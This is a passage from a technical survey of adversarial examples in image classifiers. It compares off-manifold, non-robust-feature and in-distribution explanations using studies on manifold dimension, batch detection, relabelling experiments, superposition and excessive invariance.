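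The estimate of the manifold was also coarse. Shamir and colleagues report that the rebuilt CIFAR-10 images were 7.88 away from the originals on average, while the unrestricted attack needed to move an image only about 0.3. By that measure, an ordinary photograph is much further from the estimated manifold than the attack moves it.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues asked which images a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They sampled it with a gradient search much like an adversarial attack, except that the search starts from random noise and has no limit on the size of the change. The search raises the probability of the chosen class step by step and stops once it exceeds 0.9. They used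 up to a million of the resulting images to measure the dimension of a class's manifold.

Their main measure of dimension, the participation ratio, starts from the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

dimension = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the result is 10. If one of the ten directions has a variance of 9 and the other nine each have a variance of 1, the result is 18²/90, or 3.6, because that one direction holds half the total variance.

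The other measure uses each sample's two nearest neighbours. On a d-dimensional surface, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ⁻ᵈ. When μ is 1.1, this chance is 39% in ten dimensions, 15% in twenty, and practically zero in five hundred. The method underestimates the dimension when it is high unless the number of samples is extremely large, so its results for networks are lower bounds.

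For a standard CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0%, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of 3,072, and the neighbour method gave at least 500. For natural images of a class, the two methods gave about 10 and 20 respectively. On ImageNet, a standard network's classes had more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for natural images. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

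They found the same pattern in CLIP, a 2021 model that scores how well an image matches a text. The set of images that strongly matched "a photo of a bedroom" had over 135,000 dimensions, and so did the set that matched a string of random letters. Samples from both sets looked like noise.

A network's probabilities change continuously, so any image above the 0.9 threshold is surrounded by a small ball of images that are also above it. Every such set therefore has all 3,072 dimensions in the strict mathematical sense, even for robust networks. The participation ratio instead measures how widely the samples spread. Each search starts from static, which has a participation ratio close to 3,072, and the samples keep this spread if the search ends near its starting point. The fact that the search can end there still shows that almost any static is close to an image that the network labels "cat"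 with high confidence. But the participation ratio could be the same whether the cat images form one huge region or many small, scattered pockets.

### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues connect dimension to distance with a simplified model in which the network's class is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

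(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The formula follows from splitting the distance into two parts. The difference between two random values from 0 to 1 has a variance of 1/6. Each of the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent therefore adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the remaining d directions, the random image is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and only the part of this beyond the ellipsoid's radius counts.

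With 20 dimensions out of 3,072, the first term is about 509, nearly the 512 expected between two random images. With 3,060 dimensions, it is only 2. The second term can still be large, since a tiny ball that extends in all 3,072 directions is far from almost everything. Salvatore and colleagues therefore note that dimension alone does not determine distance. In their example, which uses ellipsoids that roughly match the estimated volume of the standard network's class, the squared distance fell from about 500 at low dimension to about 50 at full dimension. This is still a distance of 7.1, four times the longest change that a limit of 8/255 permits. The model therefore explains why distances shrink, but not why they are so small in practice.

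The team then tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, most of them published between 2019 and 2024. As predicted, the more robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, with an average participation ratio of about 250 for the most robust. The squared distance from static to the class also increased as dimension fell, from close to zero for the highest-dimensional classes to about 600 for the lowest. These distances are upper bounds, because the search may not find the nearest member of the class. Repeating the search from natural images gave slightly shorter distances that closely tracked those from static. Both trends also appeared on ImageNet.

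The samples also changed as robust accuracy rose. A network with 43% robust accuracy still produced nothing recognisable for any class. At 71%, some samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer, from classes with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80.

The correlation does not establish that high dimension causes fragility, because nobody trained these networks to have low-dimensional classes, and adversarial training may change both properties. The fixed threshold of 0.9 could also by itself make a robust network's classes look smaller and further away. Standard networks often assign correctly classified test images a probability of at least 95%, while robust networks assign them only 60% to 70%, so the threshold includes most natural images for a standard network and excludes many for a robust one. Adjusting the threshold to each network's usual confidence would help separate this effect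 from real differences between the classes.

Even if high dimension causes fragility, that would explain only how close the network's "cat" region comes to a photograph of a dog, not whether the perturbed photograph lies outside the natural images. The perturbed photograph still looks like a dog, unlike the samples that start from static, which look like noise.

If natural images varied in exactly 20 directions, a random perturbation would have more than 99% of its squared length outside them, so ordinary sensor noise would also take a photograph off the manifold. Adversarially perturbed images would then be off-manifold, but this would not distinguish them from slightly grainy photographs. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know how thick the region of natural images is once it includes ordinary noise, and the number of dimensions does not determine this. Salvatore and colleagues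 do not base their account on the off-manifold claim, partly because attackers can also find errors on the manifold.

### Evidence from detection

Another approach, which doesn't require estimating the manifold, is to test whether attacked images differ statistically from clean ones. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) test whether a batch of new images could have come from the same distribution as a reference set of clean ones. To set the threshold, they pool the two sets, split them at random many times and recompute the difference between the halves each time. They flag the batch if its actual difference from the reference set is larger than 95% of the recomputed ones, so about 5% of clean batches are flagged by mistake.

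The test does not compare pixels. It uses the classifier's features, the internal values from which its last layer computes the label, and combines two statistics:

- Variance discrepancy compares how spread out the features are. In each set, the spread is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of images, so it is 0 if all the features are identical.
- Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy compares how the features react to noise. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to each image 200 times and record how its features vary together. They expect adversarial images to be less stable, because these tend to lie near decision boundaries.

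With a ResNet-18 and perturbations of up to 4/255, the combined test flagged every attacked batch of ten CIFAR-10 images. An earlier method that mainly compares average features flagged 29% of these batches.

A test for any difference between distributions might also react to harmless changes, so Zhou and colleagues tried CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had built to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set. They compared each of 30 reference sets of 100 images with 100 batches of 50, evaluating the two statistics separately. Variance discrepancy flagged 9.75% of the CIFAR-10.1 batches and the noise-based statistic flagged 7.77%, while both flagged all the attacked batches. When the researchers raised the thresholds so that only 1% of CIFAR-10.1 batches were flagged, the two statistics still flagged 99.93% and 99.57% of the attacked batches, respectively.

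This is strong evidence that these attacks produce a distribution shift, and that it differs from a mild natural shift. However, CIFAR-10.1 is very similar to CIFAR-10, so the result does not show that the test could tell attacks from fog or heavy noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that neither statistic is specific to attacks, and that a harmless shift in the same properties could also raise an alarm.

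The evidence for the off-manifold view is less direct. An attack changes the label by changing the features, so some shift in the features is expected on any theory. The abnormal spread suggests that the attacked dogs' features are unusual for any class, since the spread should have looked normal if the dogs had simply acquired the features of ordinary cats. This fits the off-manifold view, but the spread was measured in the classifier's internal values, not in the images themselves. The abnormal spread can also be hard to detect. At a perturbation limit of 1/255, variance discrepancy flagged 79% of batches from a simple one-step attack but only 26% of those from AutoAttack.

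### Batches and single images

Detecting a shift in a batch of images is much easier than deciding whether a particular image is adversarial. Suppose a score is normally distributed and an attack raises it by half a standard deviation on average. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a test on a single image would detect only 13% of attacked images. The average score of 50 images varies far less, so a test on that average would detect 97% of attacked batches. Because a batch can be clearly abnormal even if no single image in it is, a successful batch test does not show that each perturbed image lies off the manifold.

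Batch tests also lose power when only a few of the images are adversarial. When 10% of the images were attacked, with perturbations of up to 8/255, Zhou and colleagues detected 65% of batches of 50 and 96% of batches of 1,000. When 1% were attacked, they detected only 6.7% of the batches of 1,000, barely more than the false-alarm rate.

Detectors of either kind can fail against inputs designed to evade them. *Adversarial Examples and Distribution Shift* (Nadhamuni, 2021) found this for a method that examined nearby examples. Single-image detectors also have trouble when attacks are rare, even if the attacks are not designed to evade them. If ten of 1,000 images are adversarial, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about 50 clean images, so most of its alarms would be false even if it caught all ten.

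## The view that adversarial errors arise within the training distribution

A classifier can fail under attack because of something true that it learned from its training data. Suppose photographs of dogs contain a faint pattern that photographs of cats usually lack. A model trained to be accurate will use the pattern, and an attacker can then add it to a picture of a cat so that the model labels it a dog. The model learned the pattern from its training data, so no distribution shift is needed to explain why it responds to it. Some researchers make a bolder claim, that misclassified inputs belong to the training distribution and would eventually turn up in ordinary use. The two claims rest on different experiments, and either could be true without the other.

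### Useful features that are easy to reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y of +1 and −1, they distinguish:

- useful features, for which the average of y · f(x) is above zero, so that f predicts the label;
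- robustly useful features, for which this average stays above zero even after an attacker has changed each x, within the perturbation ball, to make y · f(x) as low as possible;
- useful, non-robust features, which predict the label in ordinary data but lose or reverse their correlation with it under attack.

For example, suppose the average of y · f(x) is 0.5. If an attacker can lower y · f(x) by 0.7 for every input, the average falls to −0.2, and f tends to indicate the wrong class. Ordinary training does not discourage such features. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or an ear is no more natural to a classifier than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well.

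### Training on images that look mislabelled

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues tested whether perturbations contain such features by training a new model on perturbed images with labels that look wrong to people:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule. A fixed rule might send every cat to "deer" and every deer to "dog".
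3. Perturb the image, by a Euclidean length of at most 0.5, so that the classifier gives it the target label.
4. Relabel the image as the target class. A picture that still looks like a cat is now labelled "deer".
5. Train a new classifier on these images alone, then test it on ordinary, unperturbed images with their true labels.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 with similar results. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images. Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

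| Training set | CIFAR-10, Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.3% | 96.6% | 94.1% |
| Perturbed, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% | 62.0% |
| Perturbed, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% | 33.4% |

The fixed targets are the harder test because every picture of a cat in that training set has the label "deer". A model that learned only from visible shapes would call every cat in the test set a deer and score close to zero. To label a cat correctly, the model must have learned patterns from the pictures of other animals that the attack had perturbed towards "cat". The test images are unperturbed, so those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

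This would also explain why attacks transfer between models. If two networks learn the same fragile features from the same kind of data, a perturbation that reverses those features will mislead both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the fixed-target images. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples.

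### Other ways to explain the result

An attack can also strengthen robust features slightly, and a new model could learn from those. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a feature that is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. If the targets are chosen at random, this feature is at first uncorrelated with the new labels. If each attack then moves it by 0.1 towards the target, it becomes weakly correlated with them, although the animals look much the same as before.

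In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) measured this effect by training a linear model on only ten features that he could show to be robust. With random targets, the model reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary test images, so robust features can account for a noticeable part of the result. With fixed targets, it reached 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly produced most of the accuracy in the fixed-target experiment.

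The new model may instead be copying the old one. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on images that were all mislabelled but not perturbed, and the model also generalised to the original test set. He argued that the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is a special case of learning from another model's errors. Engstrom and colleagues accept much of this description. A model that associates green backgrounds with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second model trained on that label can learn the same association. Copying explains how the new model learned such features, but not why they work on new photographs. The green-background association helps on the test set only if green backgrounds are more common in pictures of frogs.

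The formal definition of a non-robust feature is more open to criticism. In Tanay and Griffin's plane, where all natural images lie on the horizontal axis, the function x₁ + 10x₂ predicts the class perfectly, but a small vertical step reverses its prediction. The definition counts this function as a useful, non-robust feature even though the vertical coordinate carries no information about the class. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that every distribution has non-robust features in this sense, because one can always change a robust feature's values outside the data without changing its values on the data.

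Ilyas and colleagues reply that their experiment rules out this kind of feature as the whole explanation. Suppose the attacker moves the image at (1, 0) slightly down and the one at (−1, 0) slightly up, then swaps their labels. A linear classifier trained to separate the relabelled points by the widest margin would rely almost entirely on horizontal position and get every natural image wrong. The networks trained on fixed targets did much better. This is good evidence that the perturbations contain more than movement in empty directions, though it isn't proof, because a neural network need not choose the widest margin.

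### How useful the features are

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides supervised classification (training on labelled examples). They trained networks on datasets built to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, using three methods that learn without labels. One method matches altered copies of the same image, another fills in hidden patches, and the third removes noise. They then trained a linear classifier on what each network had learned.

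To compare methods, Li and colleagues divided each method's accuracy by the accuracy it reached with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio across the three methods and supervised learning was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a way of learning. This limits the sense in which the features are "useful", but a shortcut that predicts labels in new photographs is still a property of the data. The features also suit supervised learning best, which is unsurprising because Li and colleagues extracted them from supervised models.

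Non-robust features may also be more meaningful to people than noise-like perturbations suggest. In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) hypothesise that many of these features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to accidental traits of a dataset.

Such an overlap would help explain a weakness in a companion experiment. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set intended to contain only the features of an adversarially trained model. Ordinary training on it produced a fairly robust classifier, which suggested that removing non-robust features from the data removes much of the vulnerability. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026, robust accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation limit of 3/255, compared with 3.7% after training on ordinary images. At 8/255 it was only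 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the new model relearned from the supposedly robust ones.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Attackers can also find adversarial examples that do not use predictive features. In 2019, Nakkiran modified the usual gradient attack on a CIFAR-10 network so that each step moved the network's prediction towards the wrong label while keeping the predictions of ten similar networks correct. With perturbations limited to 8/255, the modified attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but succeeded against a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. The ordinary attack succeeded against the new network 52.1% of the time.

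He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with these perturbations. The new model scored 2.5% on true labels, but 75.9% of its answers matched the fixed rule that relabelled cats as deer. It had learned from the visible animals and had learned nothing useful from the perturbations. Crawford and colleagues found the same in 2026, with accuracies of 11.3% for random targets and 7.8% for fixed ones. They call these examples "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one trained network.

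Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which no fragile pattern predicts the label. Every image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 trained until it had memorised nearly all 10,000 labels, including the wrong ones, failed on almost every test image after changes of 0.01 per pixel. In this case the vulnerability came from overfitting.

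Ilyas and colleagues had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that these would remain after bugs were fixed. Crawford and colleagues estimated how common each kind is by showing each image, before and after an attack, to four other networks trained in the same way from different random starting points. If these networks hardly reacted to the perturbation, it was probably a bug. If they reacted as strongly as they do to the difference between two ordinary images from different classes, the attack had probably changed features that all the networks use.

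With a standard CIFAR-10 network, the score was below a tenth of that ordinary difference for 64.3% of successful attacks at 1/255, but for only 0.2% at 8/255. The errors closest to a photograph therefore seem to be mostly bugs, while attacks at 8/255, the limit most researchers use, seem to rely mainly on shared features. There is no sharp boundary between the two, and the measure assumes that similar networks learn similar features.

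The two kinds also respond differently to ordinary changes to the image. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images from a standard attack, 95.1% kept the wrong label. Of the images from attacks designed not to transfer, 3.9% kept the wrong label and 85.7% returned to the original one.

### Real features in improbable images

The relabelling experiment shows that perturbations contain patterns from the training distribution, but the perturbed images may still fall outside it, because a common pattern can be rare in combination with the rest of the picture.

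Suppose a classifier takes a majority vote among ten faint patterns, each of which indicates the correct class in 80% of natural images, independently of the others. More patterns are right than wrong in about 97% of images, so the classifier is accurate. To flip the answer, an attacker must make at least six patterns indicate the wrong class, which happens naturally in about 0.6% of images. If the attacker reverses all ten, the resulting combination occurs naturally in only about one in ten million images, even though each pattern is a genuine predictor of the class.

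The non-robust features account is therefore compatible with both the worst-case-shift view and a version of the off-manifold view. Nakkiran similarly describes the gradient that an attack follows as having one part that points along the manifold and adds features of the target class, and another that points off the manifold and is essentially random. The ordinary attack follows both parts, while his modified attack tries to follow only the random one.

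### Failures inside a known distribution

Researchers can check whether misclassified inputs lie inside the training distribution only if they know what that distribution is. They don't know it for photographs, but they can define it for computer-generated images. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, direction and field of view, and eleven describe each of the one to four lights. The researchers drew these numbers at random from fixed ranges. They gave all objects the same plain material and kept the background constant, so that neither could reveal the category.

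Their method, CMA-Search, starts from a correctly classified image. It tries nearby camera or light settings, renders the results and uses them to choose the next settings, without gradients. It stays within the ranges used for training, so "in distribution" means that the same random process that produced the training scenes could have produced the failing one. The object and its true label stay the same.

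For 71% of the images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, the search found a nearby failure by moving the camera, with an average change in position of 1.83% of the available range. Changing the light produced a failure in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. Three transformer models, which process an image as a sequence of patches, failed in 85% or 86% of cases when the camera moved. A later version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (2025), extends the findings to natural images from ImageNet and Co3D, a collection of real objects filmed from many angles.

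For ImageNet, the 2021 experiments used another model to generate views from slightly different camera positions. Both a ResNet-18 and CLIP misclassified some of these views. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that the views are only approximately in distribution, because nobody knows the true distribution of ImageNet photographs and the generated views may contain errors.

The rendered images avoid that problem, but the high failure rates also have a simpler explanation. The models correctly classified only 58% to 82% of ordinary test renderings of the objects they had trained on, with the ResNet-18 at 75%. Since the ResNet-18 already misclassified one scene in four, a failure near a correctly classified image is not very surprising. If each nearby scene had even a 5% chance of failing, independently of the others, 60 random tries would find at least one failure 95% of the time. Ford and colleagues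 make the same kind of argument about noise.

A simpler experiment by Madan and colleagues is more informative because its models were over 99% accurate. Each input was a list of numbers, all drawn from −10 to 10 for one class and from 20 to 40 for the other. A decision tree can easily separate these classes, but unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search found an in-distribution failure close to almost every correctly classified point. Robustness required almost a hundred times as much training data with 100 numbers per input as with 20. With 500 numbers, ten million training points were not enough.

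Madan and colleagues attribute these failures to the scarcity of training data near the true boundary between the classes, which lets a model place its own boundary slightly wrong and still pass a random test. If a model with 20 inputs erred only where every number was in the top quarter of its range, a random point would land in that region about once in a trillion draws. A test set would almost certainly miss the region, even though it is inside the distribution. An input can therefore be in distribution but very unlikely. These errors resemble the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues described, except that they form a continuous region near a boundary.

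The search shows that models can fail on inputs from within the training distribution, but not that pixel attacks find the same failures, because a small camera movement can change many pixels greatly and a pixel perturbation may not match any camera setting.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Stutz and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, found that regular adversarial examples leave the data manifold, as many researchers had assumed. They also found on-manifold adversarial examples, which are misclassified without leaving it. Where the manifold was unknown, they approximated it with a generative model, a network that turns a short code into a realistic image. An attacker can then search over the code instead of the pixels, much as CMA-Search varies the camera.

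An on-manifold adversarial example is close to an ordinary test error, because the same input could have appeared in the test set. Stutz and colleagues found that robustness to on-manifold examples is related to generalisation, meaning accuracy on new data, and that training on such examples improves generalisation. For regular adversarial examples, by contrast, better generalisation within a given type of model, for instance from more training data, did not reduce robustness, so the two goals need not conflict. To the extent that the approximate manifolds were accurate, these results support the in-distribution view for on-manifold errors and the off-manifold view for most pixel attacks.

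### Superposition

Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that adversarial examples come at least partly from how networks store features. A network can represent a feature as a direction in the space of its internal values. A 20-dimensional space can hold only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Storing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition. It works well if few features are active at once, but each active feature slightly activates the others that overlap with it.

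Suppose a "dog" feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features. If one of these is active at a strength of 1, it adds 0.1 to "dog", and the network can learn to ignore "dog" values below 0.3. An attacker who activates all 50 at a strength of 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.5, which exceeds the threshold. If the inputs are the feature values themselves, this change has a Euclidean length of about 0.71, compared with 1 for activating a single feature fully. The attacker can do the same at each layer.

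Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 internal values and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability to attack generally rose with it. Vulnerability dropped temporarily when the features formed opposite pairs, so their arrangement matters as well as the amount of superposition. The effect also ran in the other direction, since adversarial training reduced superposition.

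Gorton and Lewis could not directly control superposition in a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, so they trained sparse autoencoders, which approximately reconstruct a network's internal values from a small number of active features. The autoencoders were more accurate on adversarially trained networks, which suggests that these networks had less superposition. In the last stage of a network, clean images activated about 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, compared with about 351 for images from a multi-step attack and 128 for images from a one-step attack. Gorton and Lewis note that these measures are indirect and that other causes may contribute.

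Superposition develops while a network learns from ordinary data, so it originates within the training distribution. But Gorton and Lewis say that interference between features is small on that distribution and large only in the worst case, when many features that seldom occur together become active at once. Their theory therefore attributes the errors to real features in improbable inputs, as in the example of ten faint patterns. The multi-step attack is consistent with this, since it activates a large number of features.

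### An observation that would separate the views

Training a standard model on more natural photographs would not show whether its adversarial errors come from non-robust features or from its behavior off the data manifold, because the errors would persist under either explanation. The model would keep using a fragile pattern if it predicts the label, and it would remain untrained in directions where photographs do not vary.

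A more decisive experiment would remove the fragile patterns and keep the empty directions. Researchers could render scenes from known parameters so that only large, visible shapes predict the label, train a standard network until it makes almost no errors on new scenes, and then search for small pixel perturbations that change its predictions. If the network were robust to them, this would support the view that attacks mainly exploit predictive features. If it were as vulnerable as a network trained on photographs, and a new model trained on its perturbations learned nothing about unperturbed scenes, this would support the off-manifold view.

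Nakkiran's black and white squares come close to this test. According to Engstrom and colleagues, standard networks trained on them are not vulnerable when there is no label noise or overfitting. This favours the features account, but the noise varies every pixel independently, so the training data varies in directions that rendered scenes or photographs would not.

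## How adversarial perturbations differ from meaningful changes in a scene

The three views explain the same errors but lead to different expectations about whether a network that resists adversarial perturbations will also do better on foggy photographs. If a perturbation is just the worst of many possible shifts, the network should do better. If perturbed images lie outside the natural data, resisting them should help little with foggy photographs, which lie inside it. If the errors come from fragile patterns that predict the label, the effect should depend on which patterns the network stops using and what it relies on instead.

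Testing these expectations requires a way to tell the two kinds of change apart. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, treat both as covariate shift and separate them by intention. An adversary makes one kind on purpose, while the other comes from measurement conditions such as lighting or orientation. But an engineer cannot check intention from an image, and how the image was produced is more informative.

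### Scene parameters and sensor noise

A photograph can be written as

x = g(s) + n

Here s is a list of scene parameters, such as the objects present, their poses, the camera's position, the light and the weather. The function g is the physical process that turns a scene into a noiseless image, and n is sensor noise, the small random errors that a camera adds to each pixel value. A graphics program approximates g, which let Madan and colleagues search over camera and light settings instead of pixels.

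Fog is a change in s. In the usual physical approximation, a fraction t = e^(−βD) of the light from an object at distance D reaches the camera, where β is the density of the fog. The fog's own grey brightness, A, makes up the rest:

foggy value = t × clear value + (1 − t) × A

Suppose half the light from the stop sign gets through and A is 180. A red value of 200 becomes 190, and a green value of 30 becomes 105, so the sign fades towards grey. Only a quarter of the light gets through from trees twice as far away. Nearly every pixel changes, but β and A determine all the changes, given the distances in the scene.

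If 30 parameters of a scene can vary, small changes to them can move the image in at most 30 independent directions. An attacker, by contrast, can change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-sized image separately, and nothing in the attacker's search steers the perturbation towards a pattern that weather or a camera movement would produce.

Sensor noise can take any form, so it could in principle produce the pattern, but this is very unlikely. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 2/255 per value, and the attack moves every value by exactly 2/255. Both changes have a typical length of about 0.43, but the noise would have to be 55 standard deviations from its mean to move the image as far in the attack's direction as the attack does. Even if the decision boundary were flat and only a tenth of the way along the attack's path, noise would cross it in about one photograph in 67 million.

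Fog corresponds to a setting of the scene parameters, but a pixel perturbation usually doesn't. Whether it does depends on which parameters are included. If they include the surface of a sign, then a pattern that an attacker prints on a sticker and puts on the sign corresponds to a setting, and any passing camera will photograph it. A faint pattern across the sky behind the sign would still not correspond to any scene.

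An image that no scene would produce can still have a correct label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) assume in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that people can agree on labels for many inputs that have no chance of appearing in the data, and suggest that these may include adversarial inputs. For example, people still recognize a stop sign when a faint pattern is added to it.

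### Changes of label and changes of answer

The scene parameters describe where a change comes from, but not whether it matters for the task. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call a change "semantic" if it alters the true label and "nuisance" if it does not. Either kind of change may or may not alter the model's answer, which gives four cases for a photograph that the model initially labels correctly.

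| | The model's answer stays the same | The model's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| The true label stays the same | Natural shifts that the model handles, such as light fog; attacks that fail | Adversarial examples; natural shifts that cause errors, such as dense fog |
| The true label changes | Excessive invariance: a crew replaces the stop sign with a speed-limit sign, and the model still answers "stop sign" | Real changes of object that the model registers, such as answering "speed limit" after the replacement |

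Adversarial examples and natural shifts that cause errors both change a model's answer without changing the correct label. A definition based only on labels and answers therefore can't distinguish a perturbed sign from a foggy one, so it must also refer to the scene parameters.

The cells classify changes to images, and Jacobsen and colleagues point out that one image can fall into two cells, depending on which image it was made from. For example, a model might classify a picture of a speed-limit sign as a stop sign. If the picture was made from another speed-limit picture that the model got right, the change altered the model's answer but kept the true label. If it was made from a stop-sign picture, the true label changed and the model's answer stayed "stop sign".

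Tramèr and colleagues limit the size of the change when they define invariance errors. Without a limit, one could start from any handwritten 3 and pick any 8 that the model misreads as a 3, so an ordinary test error would count as a new kind of attack. They also exclude changes that make an image impossible for anyone to label.

Carvalho and colleagues propose a robustness measure that compares a model's confidence on original and shifted data without using the true labels. By design, it rates a classifier that always gives the same answer as robust, since no shift affects such a classifier. This is reasonable for covariate shift, where the labels stay fixed by definition. But if a road crew removed a stop sign, the correct label would change and the same classifier would still answer "stop sign".

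### Excessive invariance

In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues showed how much of an image could change without any effect on a network's output. They built an invertible network, meaning one that can also run backwards and recover the exact image from its final values. It had as many final values as the image had pixel values. It used 1,000 of them as scores for the ImageNet classes and ignored the rest. They could then combine two photographs:

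1. Run the first photograph through the network and keep its 1,000 class scores.
2. Run the second one through and keep all the values that the network ignores.
3. Join the two sets of values and run the network backwards to get a new image.

The new image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as it gave the first photograph. The network was about as accurate as a ResNet-18, with an ImageNet error rate of 29.5% compared with 30.4%. A gradient search produced nearly the same effect in a ResNet-152, which is not invertible.

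These images were constructed by joining values that may never occur together in a natural photograph, so the experiment does not show that the network regularly confuses ordinary pictures of different objects. Like adversarial examples, the images expose errors that a test set would rarely reveal.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard training objective, which rewards a network for using enough evidence to predict the label but not for using all of it. If colour alone separates stop signs from speed-limit signs in the training data, the network gains little by also learning the shape. Their remedy is to add a second classifier, which is trained to predict the label from the ignored values, and to train the network to make this classifier fail. Information about the label then has to go into the class scores.

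Adversarial training can make the problem worse. For each image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest change that turns it into a member of another class. If developers train a model to give the same answer throughout a perturbation ball with a radius larger than ε\*, that answer must be wrong somewhere in the ball. A smaller ball avoids this error but leaves the model vulnerable to larger changes that don't alter the class.

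No choice of ε fixes both problems, because pixel distance does not measure how much an image's meaning has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, which changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. Under an ideal distance measure, every image of a goldfinch would be closer to other goldfinches than to anything else. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier, because anyone who had it could label a new image by finding the nearest labelled one.

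They tested the argument in 2020 on the handwritten digits of MNIST. For each digit, a program looked for the closest training digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and altered the image to resemble it more closely, within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of people agreed on a new one.

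With a limit of 0.4 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1), the program changed the label of 37% of the images, and hand editing changed 88%. With a limit of 0.3, the figures were 21% and 26%.

The researchers tested several networks on the program's successes, counting an answer as correct if it matched the new label. At a limit of 0.3, an undefended network was right 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one was never right. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) had already reported that networks trained to resist small perturbations were more vulnerable than undefended ones to changes that alter the correct label.

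One network came with a proof that it would give the original label for at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On 100 of the program's images, it gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched the people's only 63% of the time. On the digits edited by hand, its labels matched theirs 12% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof was correct, but it assumed that a change within the limit does not change the true label.

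These limits are very large. A change of 0.4 is 102 of the 255 brightness levels, compared with the usual 8, and the results do not show that labels change at 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues used MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness to changes that big. But they also found that networks trained with limits below 0.1 were already more vulnerable to the label-changing edits than undefended ones. Those edits were larger than the training limits, so a network can be invariant to changes well beyond the range it was trained to ignore.

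Such networks still do well on ordinary test digits because MNIST digits are centred and straightened. The awkward in-between shapes hardly occur, so errors on them have little effect on test accuracy. The data also contain patterns that are too robust. The number of bright pixels, for example, is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and survives changes of 0.4 per pixel, although people don't define an 8 that way. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits discouraged such shortcuts and brought networks closer to people's labels, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse than an undefended one.

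### Whether perturbations also affect people

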